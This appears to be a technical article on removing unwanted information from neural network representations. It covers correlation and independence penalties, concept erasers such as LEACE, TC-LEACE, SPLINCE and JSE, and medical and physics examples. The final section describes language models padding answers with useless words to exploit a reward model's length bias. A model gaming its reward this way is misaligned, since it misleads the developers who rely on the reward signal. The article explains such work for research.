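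Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, used the same loss in CF-Net and added a more direct test. After training the network on the HIV scans, they froze its features, trained a new age predictor on them from scratch and applied it to healthy people who were not in its training data. The correlation between predicted and true age was 0.95 with an ordinary network's features and 0.12 with CF-Net's. With 223 healthy people, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.25, so some age information may remain. The new predictor also had the same design as the adversary, and a more powerful one might recover more.

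Removing age changed which patients the network recognised. In an age-matched subset, the ordinary network identified 36.3% of the younger people with HIV, and CF-Net identified 62.7%. Balanced accuracy on the whole subset was 68.4% for the ordinary network and 74.2% for CF-Net.

Zhao and colleagues also classified sex from brain scans of 674 adolescents, with pubertal development as the confounder. Compared with an ordinary network, the best version of CF-Net had lower balanced accuracy overall (88.8% versus 90.3%) but higher balanced accuracy for adolescents at an early stage of puberty (87.8% versus 79.5%). The ordinary network did better overall partly because the girls in the study were further along in puberty than the boys, so it could use pubertal development to predict sex.

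### Comparisons with linear methods

Kasieczka and Shih compared distance correlation with several older methods on a task from the Large Hadron Collider. A network had to distinguish sprays of particles produced by W bosons from ordinary background. Physicists search for new particles by looking for bumps in the distribution of masses, and a classifier that selects some masses more often than others can create a false bump in the background. The penalty was therefore dcor² between the classifier's output and the mass, computed on background examples only.

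At the same level of independence from mass, networks trained with the distance penalty rejected about as much background as networks trained with an adversary. This held for a network that took a few summary variables as input and for a larger one that processed images. The distance penalty added one setting, its weight. Adversarial training needed a second network, which predicted the mass as a mixture of 20 bell curves. It also needed three phases of training and separate learning rates for the two networks.

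Kasieczka and Shih rejected Pearson correlation because it can be zero under nonlinear dependence, and didn't test it as a penalty. One older method in their comparison subtracts a linear function of the mass, but they applied it to a single hand-made variable, not a neural network. Their results therefore support distance correlation as a simpler substitute for an adversary, but don't measure its advantage over a linear penalty. The results also concern a single output, which avoids the dilution that affects a whole layer. Reweighting the training data to give signal and background the same mass distribution did as well as distance correlation at one level of independence, but couldn't reach other levels. *Decorrelation using optimal transport* lists distance correlation among the established training penalties in this field, alongside adversaries and penalties on the moments of distributions.

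Zhang and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear versions of StableNet. Without the random functions, the method removes only linear correlation between units. They report that also removing nonlinear dependence improved results on NICO, a collection of images of animals and vehicles in varied settings. The full method correctly classified 59.8% of images from unfamiliar settings, compared with 51.7% for a standard ResNet-18. But these figures measure accuracy in new settings, not how much information about a label the units still hold.

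*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison. Concept-residual models predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, then use them to choose an answer. A second group of units, the residual, carries information that the concepts leave out. If the residual also encodes the concepts, correcting a wrong concept may not change the answer.

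They trained separate models with no penalty, a penalty on the squared covariance between concepts and residual, whitening, and a penalty on the mutual information between concepts and residual. Whitening rescales and rotates the units so that no two are correlated. Mutual information is zero only when the concepts and residual are independent, and the penalty estimates it with an extra network that predicts the residual from the concepts. They tested each model by replacing an image's concepts with those of another image chosen at random. A model that relies on its concepts should then do badly, so lower accuracy is better in the "wrong concepts" columns. The three data sets are CIFAR-100 (everyday objects, with 20 broad categories as the concepts), CUB (bird species) and OAI (the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays).

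| Method | CIFAR-100: normal | CIFAR-100: wrong concepts | CUB: normal | CUB: wrong concepts | OAI: normal | OAI: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60% | 59% | 79% | 75% | 72% | 67% |
| Covariance penalty | 60% | 59% | 79% | 61% | 72% | 56% |
| Whitening | 60% | 59% | 79% | 60% | 71% | 38% |
| Mutual information | 60% | 8% | 76% | 19% | 67% | 40% |

On CIFAR-100, neither linear method made the model rely on its concepts, while the mutual information penalty did so without lowering normal accuracy. It also gave the highest accuracy when the researchers supplied the correct concepts, 83% compared with 73% for the covariance penalty and 68% for whitening. On CUB, the linear methods helped somewhat and the mutual information penalty helped much more, but it lowered normal accuracy by 3 percentage points.

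A residual could defeat a linear penalty here, as a small example shows. Suppose "animal" includes cats and dogs and "vehicle" includes cars and buses. The residual places cats at (1, 0), dogs at (−1, 0), cars at (0, 1) and buses at (0, −1), which is the exclusive-or code rotated by 45 degrees. Each category averages to the centre, so neither coordinate correlates with the category. But a single layer can compute the four scores $x$, $-x$, $y$ and $-y$, and the highest score always identifies the object and therefore its category.

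The covariance penalty may also have been needlessly weak. The paper's formula leaves out every pair in which the concept and the residual unit have the same index, and it doesn't subtract the averages. If the code follows the formula, a CIFAR-100 model could copy each of the 20 categories into the residual unit with the same index without penalty. The formula also uses covariance, which the network can lower by shrinking the residual. A squared-correlation penalty on all pairs might have done better. Whitening has neither defect and still failed on CIFAR-100, although the paper's version can leave part of the correlation in place.

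On OAI, whitening was enough by this test. With wrong concepts, the whitened model's accuracy was 38%, close to the 39% of a model with no residual, and its normal accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than with the mutual information penalty. But when Zabounidis and colleagues randomised the residual instead, accuracy fell to 56% with whitening and 66% with the mutual information penalty, so the whitened model relied more on its residual than the model trained with the penalty.

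They also checked which measure of leakage best predicts a model's accuracy when it receives the correct concepts. On CIFAR-100 and OAI, mutual information predicted this accuracy better than cross-correlation for every residual larger than one unit. On CUB, cross-correlation was better for five of the seven residual sizes. Each setting had only three training runs, so the ranking for any one size is uncertain.

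A linear penalty is sometimes enough to catch a nonlinear effect. In *Novel multi-omics deconfounding variational autoencoders can obtain meaningful disease subtyping*, Li, Katz and colleagues (2024) added artificial confounders to genetic data from 2,547 cancer patients. In the nonlinear case, the confounder ranged from 0 to 5 and its square shifted the data. Over that range, the confounder and its square have a correlation of 0.96, so a linear penalty would detect most of the effect. A linear measure would miss the square if the values were instead symmetric around zero, for example from −2.5 to 2.5.

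Li and colleagues compared four ways of removing the confounders, including adversarial training and a regularisation term in the loss. The most successful was a conditional autoencoder, which receives the confounder as a separate input. They judged adversarial training insufficient. This fits the weak-adversary problem, although a better-tuned adversary might have worked better.

A linear penalty is also enough when the classes differ only in their average activations, because equalizing the averages then makes the two distributions identical. However, a trained network may develop activations whose spread or shape differs between classes, particularly if encoding the label helps it perform its task. Training with the linear penalty and then testing the finished layer with nonlinear probes is therefore an easy first step. If those probes can predict the label, a kernel penalty or an adversary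 is worth the extra work.

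## When the penalised label is related to the task

Suppose a network has to decide whether a text is about travel, while a penalty discourages its units from correlating with a label for whether the text mentions a country. Travel texts often mention countries, so a unit that does the task well will also correlate with the country label. Say half of the texts are about travel, half mention a country, and the two labels agree on 80% of texts. If each label is 1 for yes and −1 for no, their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A unit that copies the task label therefore has a squared correlation of 0.36 with the country label and incurs a large penalty, although it contains no information about countries beyond what the task label implies.

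The network can lower this penalty by weakening the unit's response to travel, which hurts the task. If it can also detect countries, it can instead subtract a multiple of that signal from the unit. The resulting unit, $t-0.6c$, has exactly zero covariance with $c$. The table gives the unit's values and the share of texts with each.

| | Mentions a country | Mentions no country |
|---|---|---|
| About travel | 0.4 (40% of texts) | 1.6 (10%) |
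| Not about travel | −1.6 (10%) | −0.4 (40%) |

Both columns average zero, so the unit's penalty is zero. But its four values now identify both labels. The plain copy of $t$ predicted the country label with 80% accuracy, and a nonlinear probe on the new unit predicts it with 100%, so removing the correlation made the concept easier to recover in this example.

### What zero correlation costs the task

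The sign of $t-0.6c$ still gives the task answer, but a travel text with a country now scores only 0.8 above a non-travel text without one, compared with 2 for the plain copy. The gap between a travel text without a country and a non-travel text with one has grown to 3.2. Once the unit contains noise, the smaller gap causes errors on the most common texts.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, derive a formula for this cost. Let $\beta$ be the share of travel texts among texts with a country minus the share among the rest, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the task classes for texts with the same country label, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread in all four groups, equal averages for the two concept classes give

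$$\text{AUC}_{\text{common}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{reverse}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1+\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

For positive $\beta$, "common" pairs follow the association between the labels and "reverse" pairs go against it. At 80% agreement, 64% of all pairs of one travel and one non-travel text are common and only 4% are reverse. In the other 32%, both texts have the same country label, and the formula assumes that the AUC for these pairs doesn't change.

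The next table applies the formula to balanced labels and a readout with $\Delta=2$. This readout has a task AUC of 0.92 if nothing forces the averages to be equal.

| Agreement between labels | Correlation | $r^2$ of a unit that copies the task | Task AUC at zero covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
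| 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

If the penalised label is only weakly associated with the task, the penalty reduces task performance slightly, but the loss rises steeply as the association strengthens. This applies to a linear readout, but a network with further layers can use the task information nonlinearly and may lose much less.

### Why a linear readout can't avoid the conflict

He and colleagues prove that if a layer has zero covariance with the concept and $\beta$ isn't zero, any weighted sum of its units that has different averages for the two task classes must also have different averages for the two concept classes within at least one task class.

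To see why, suppose a score's average depends only on the task class and is $g_+$ for travel texts and $g_-$ for the rest. If a share $\pi_1$ of the country texts are about travel, the score averages $g_-+\pi_1(g_+-g_-)$ over them. Over texts without a country, where the share is $\pi_0$, it averages $g_-+\pi_0(g_+-g_-)$. The difference between these averages is

$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(g_+-g_-)=\beta\,(g_+-g_-).$$

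Zero covariance requires this difference to be zero, so $g_+=g_-$ and the score has no linear task signal. A score with zero covariance can keep that signal only if it also depends on the concept within the task classes, as $t-0.6c$ does.

The proof assumes two yes/no labels and that all four combinations occur. It doesn't assume how the layer reached zero covariance, so it applies to a correlation penalty as well as an eraser. He and colleagues also prove a version for full independence, so the same conflict arises with kernel penalties and adversaries. If a layer is independent of the concept, any linear or nonlinear score computed from it that carries task information must depend on the concept within at least one task class.

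Even when the penalised label is unrelated to the task label, activations can still correlate with it within each task class. In the BlueDot network, food and country were nearly independent, but the country code's correlation with the country label had opposite signs in food texts and other texts, so the two correlations cancelled overall.

### Penalising correlation within each task class

The law of total covariance separates the covariance that the task explains from the rest:

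$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,c)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,c\mid t)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb E[h_j\mid t],\,\mathbb E[c\mid t]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the average covariance within the task classes. The last term arises because the task classes differ both in the unit's average activation and in how often the concept occurs. For the copy of $t$, the within-class term is 0 and the task term is 0.6. For $t-0.6c$, the terms are −0.384 and 0.384. An ordinary penalty is therefore positive for the copy but zero for $t-0.6c$, where the two terms cancel.

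A within-class penalty computes the squared correlation separately for travel texts and other texts, then averages the results, for example in proportion to class size. The copy of $t$ is not penalised if it contains a little unrelated noise. Without noise, it is constant within each class and its correlation is undefined. The unit $t-0.6c$ has a correlation of −1 in each class and receives the maximum penalty. Squaring before averaging prevents the opposite correlations in the BlueDot code from cancelling again.

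Some of the earlier methods already take the task into account. Beutel and colleagues, like Kasieczka and Shih, measured dependence within a single task class, and Lu and colleagues included the correct answer in their regression.

A within-class penalty is right when the aim is to stop a layer from revealing more about the concept than the task answer does. If a disease is more common in older people, an accurate diagnosis reveals something about age, and the penalty allows that. The penalty still discourages the network from estimating age to distinguish between patients with the same diagnosis.

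A within-class penalty is the wrong remedy if no one should be able to infer the concept from the layer, since the layer will still correlate with the concept in proportion to its task signal. The penalty also depends on sound task labels. If past hiring decisions were biased against women, a network trained to reproduce them could copy the bias into its output without incurring any within-class penalty.

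The within-class version needs more data because it depends on the rarer combinations of labels. In a batch of 64 texts with 80% agreement, each task class contains about 26 texts with the usual concept label and 6 with the other. The estimated gap between these two groups has about three times the sampling variance of the same gap estimated over the whole batch. At 95% agreement, about one batch in five contains no travel text without a country.

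It helps to draw equal numbers of texts from all four combinations of task and concept labels, which makes the two labels uncorrelated within the batch. Even the ordinary penalty is then zero for a copy of $t$, while $t-0.6c$ has a squared correlation of 0.26 with $c$. However, opposite correlations in the two classes can still cancel in the ordinary penalty. The rare texts are also repeated many times, so the network may memorise them.

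### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues measured the conflict on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, a sign that the patient has had treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others.

They erased the tube label from the activation vectors of RAD-DINO, an already trained image model, in two ways. LEACE made the average vector equal for images with and without a tube. Their method, TC-LEACE, did this within each diagnosis group. It applies the same transformation to every image, so it doesn't require a new patient's diagnosis. They trained the pneumothorax probes on the patients used to fit the erasers, trained the tube probes on separate patients, and tested both on a third group. The table gives AUCs, and the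 last two rows compare only images with the same diagnosis.

| What the probe predicts | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, over all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, combined attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

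The combined attack uses a linear probe or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data. For comparisons within a diagnosis, the probes also received the diagnosis as input.

LEACE substantially reduced the linear pneumothorax probe's performance but lowered the neural network's by only 0.021. The errors followed the pattern in the travel example. Before erasure, the linear probe was better at distinguishing patients with a tube from healthy-looking images than patients without one. After LEACE, it was much worse at distinguishing patients with a tube, with an AUC of about 0.61 compared with 0.81 for those without. TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the performance the linear probe had lost.

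After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. A common check would have missed this. It compares the AUC of a probe that sees only the activations, 0.804, with the AUC from predicting the tube by diagnosis alone, 0.886. Because the probe scored lower, an auditor might conclude that the activations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. A score above 0.886 would have proved leakage within the diagnosis groups, but a lower score doesn't rule it out.

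Some of the linear signal within the groups came from sampling error, because an eraser fitted on some patients doesn't exactly equalise the averages for others. He and colleagues separated this error from the underlying conflict by fitting both erasers on the same activations they then probed. After LEACE, a linear probe reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, the scores were 0.502 and 0.483. The conflict was therefore real in these data, but its linear part was small.

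TC-LEACE mainly preserved the task signal and did not improve protection for new patients. Its AUC within diagnosis groups was almost the same as LEACE's, and neural networks could still recover the protected information after either method.

The X-rays also show how much data a within-class method can need. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available for fitting each eraser in 768 dimensions. A formula in the paper gives a rough upper limit on the linear signal left in new data by sampling error, assuming that an attacker knows the best direction. With these sample sizes, the limit is an AUC of about 0.76 for LEACE over all images. For TC-LEACE, it is about 0.83 in the pneumothorax group but 0.98 in the other group. Real attackers have to estimate the direction and do far worse. A within-class penalty would face the same shortage of data in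 training, since more than half of random batches of 64 would contain no image of a tube without a pneumothorax.

One defence, which regresses the activations on the tube label and subtracts the label's contribution, made the leak worse. It resembles the metadata normalization layer of Lu and colleagues but leaves the task label out of the regression. A neural network's AUC within diagnosis groups rose from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO's activations and from 0.803 to 0.946 on BiomedCLIP's. The travel example shows how this can happen. Regressing $t$ on $c$ gives a slope of 0.6, so subtracting the fitted part turns a unit that was a harmless copy of the task label into $t-0.6c$. If the regression also included $t$, the slope for $c$ would be zero and the unit would not change.

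The medical evidence comes from one pair of labels, and exploratory tests on the same data had shaped one of the hypotheses. He and colleagues therefore also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes on celebrity photographs, using four image models. After LEACE, the average AUC within task classes was still 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model. A linear probe without access to the task label scored only 0.538 to 0.554, so most of the remaining information was nonlinear.

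In most of these pairs, the labels were only weakly related and LEACE did little harm to the task. In the third of label pairs with the strongest relation, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss on pairs of images with different concept labels. In the third with the weakest relation, it was very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. Its average benefit over all label pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

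All of these experiments edited finished activations, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to networks trained with a within-class penalty.

### Keeping the task's covariance

SPLINCE, called SPLICE in an earlier version, tries to protect the task differently. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) designed it in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* to remove all covariance with the concept while leaving every unit's covariance with the task unchanged.

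Let $u$ be the list of the units' covariances with the concept and $v$ the list of their covariances with the task. For a yes/no concept and centred activations, a projection of the form

$$h' = h-\frac{a\cdot h}{a\cdot u}\,u,\qquad a\cdot v=0,\quad a\cdot u\neq 0,$$

does both jobs. The same transformation acts on the covariances, so it turns $u$ into zero and leaves $v$ unchanged. The projection is called oblique because it generally moves points at a slant instead of at right angles to the space that remains. A suitable $a$ exists unless $u$ and $v$ are parallel, in which case removing one necessarily removes the other.

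But preserving a layer's covariance with the task label does not avoid the conflict. He and colleagues point out that when the task and concept labels are related, a layer that has a linear task signal and zero covariance with the concept overall must still covary with the concept within at least one task class. SPLINCE keeps the task signal by design, so its output also has this within-class covariance.

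A layer with two units, $h_1=t$ and $h_2=c$, makes the comparison concrete. With 80% agreement, each method leaves the following.

| Method | First unit | Second unit | Best possible accuracy on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $t$ | $c$ | 100% |
| LEACE | $t-0.6c$ | 0 | 100% |
| SPLINCE | $1.56\,(t-0.6c)$ | $0.94\,(t-0.6c)$ | 100% |
| TC-LEACE | $t$ | $0.6t$ | 80% |

LEACE and SPLINCE leave the same information on different scales. SPLINCE enlarges what remains enough to restore the original covariances of 1 and 0.6 with the task. This could help a later layer whose weights are fixed, or a classifier trained with a penalty on large weights. A linear classifier retrained without such a penalty can undo the scaling and make the same predictions after either method. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that the results of retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009 between the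 two methods.

### Estimating the task and the concept together

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method, which tries to find which directions belong to the concept and which to the task before it removes anything. It does this because a classifier trained to predict the concept will also use task features when the two are correlated. For example, a classifier that predicts a grassy background may rely on a cow's horns, so deleting the direction it uses also removes information about the cow.

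Joint subspace estimation (JSE) fits two logistic regressions at once, one for the concept and one for the task, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. It removes the task direction and refits both regressions until it finds no further task direction. It then takes the concept direction from the last fit, removes it from the original activations and starts again.

JSE uses statistical tests to determine when to stop. A direction counts as part of the concept only if it predicts the concept better than always guessing the more common class, and better than it predicts the task. In the two-unit layer, JSE should identify the second unit as the concept and delete it. That would leave just $t$, which predicts the concept with only 80% accuracy.

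JSE assumes that a network represents the concept and the task along linear directions, and that the two sets of directions are perpendicular. A trained network may violate either assumption. The method still allows the concept and the task to be correlated, because perpendicular directions don't imply independent features.

Holstege and colleagues fitted several erasers on data in which the concept and task labels were related, then tested task classifiers on data in which they were not. One task was to identify waterbirds, which usually appeared on water, and another was to identify blond hair, which was related to sex. The third was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with two exclamation marks as the unwanted cue. Holstege and colleagues report that JSE beat the other erasers on both image tasks and on artificial data, especially when the association was strong, but did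 about as well as LEACE on the text task. They suspect that the concept and the task overlapped in the text model's activations, which would violate the assumption that their directions are perpendicular.

Another test used a text model trained on the task without the exclamation marks. Removing information about them from its activations shouldn't affect its answers, so any loss of accuracy would show that an eraser had removed task information. JSE was the only eraser that caused no loss.

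If travel and countries became unrelated in new texts, a plain copy of $t$ would have no correlation with the country label, but $t-0.6c$ would have a squared correlation of 0.26. In the same study, Holstege and colleagues found a similar effect with LEACE, which left the concept's feature partly recoverable in artificial data without the association. After LEACE and two other erasers, image classifiers also did much worse on the usual combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on unusual ones, such as landbirds on water. This pattern would be expected if the background lowered the classifier's score for the answer it used to support.

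### Length and quality in reward models

The same problem arises in language-model training. Developers often train a reward model to score answers, using pairs that people have compared. They then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so the language model can raise its score by adding useless words.

ODIN, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, uses Pearson correlation to separate length from quality. The reward model produces a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$ from the same internal activations, and their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. An extra loss,

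$$|\mathrm{corr}(r_Q,\text{length})|-\mathrm{corr}(r_L,\text{length}),$$

pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and raises that of the length score. After training the reward model, developers discard the length score and use only the quality score to train the language model. Chen and colleagues reported that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and that the resulting language models improved.

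ODIN applies the penalty to an output score instead of a hidden neuron, so weak correlations can't add up across many units as they can in a hidden layer. But the score can still depend on length nonlinearly. Suppose answers of 100, 200, 400 and 800 words are equally common, and a reward model adds one point each time the length doubles. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line leaves the following scores.

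| Length in words | Original score | Score with zero correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 800 | 3 | −0.2 |

The corrected score no longer favours the longest answers, but a language model that writes 100 words can still gain 0.8 points by writing 400. If most of its answers then fall between 100 and 400 words, score and length are again clearly correlated across its answers.

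FiMi-RM, a method from 2025, addresses this by estimating the shape of the bias. It trains an ordinary reward model, fits a small second model to the curve that relates length to reward, and uses that curve to correct the reward model. Information-theoretic methods instead penalise the mutual information between reward and length. Either approach could detect the curve in the table with enough data and a flexible enough estimator.

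A correlation penalty can miss even a linear length bias if it pools answers to different prompts. A reward model is usually trained only on the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to that prompt doesn't change the training loss. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with scores of 0 and 1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words with scores of −0.25 and 0.75. The correlation between length and score over all four answers is zero, but the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. Correlating the difference in score with the difference in length within each pair would detect this bias if the order of the two answers is random.

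Removing the whole relationship between length and reward can also be a mistake. A good proof may need more steps than a bad one, and a useful explanation may need an example. If better answers tend to be longer for such reasons, an accurate quality score will correlate with length, just as the travel unit correlates with countries. Forcing that correlation to zero would lower the scores of long answers even when the extra words are useful, and so would a penalty on nonlinear dependence.

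For a reward model, the equivalent of a within-class penalty would compare long and short answers of equal quality. But the available quality labels are usually the human preferences the model was trained on, which may already favour longer answers. Developers would need a separate measure of quality, such as whether a proof is correct or how many required facts an answer includes.
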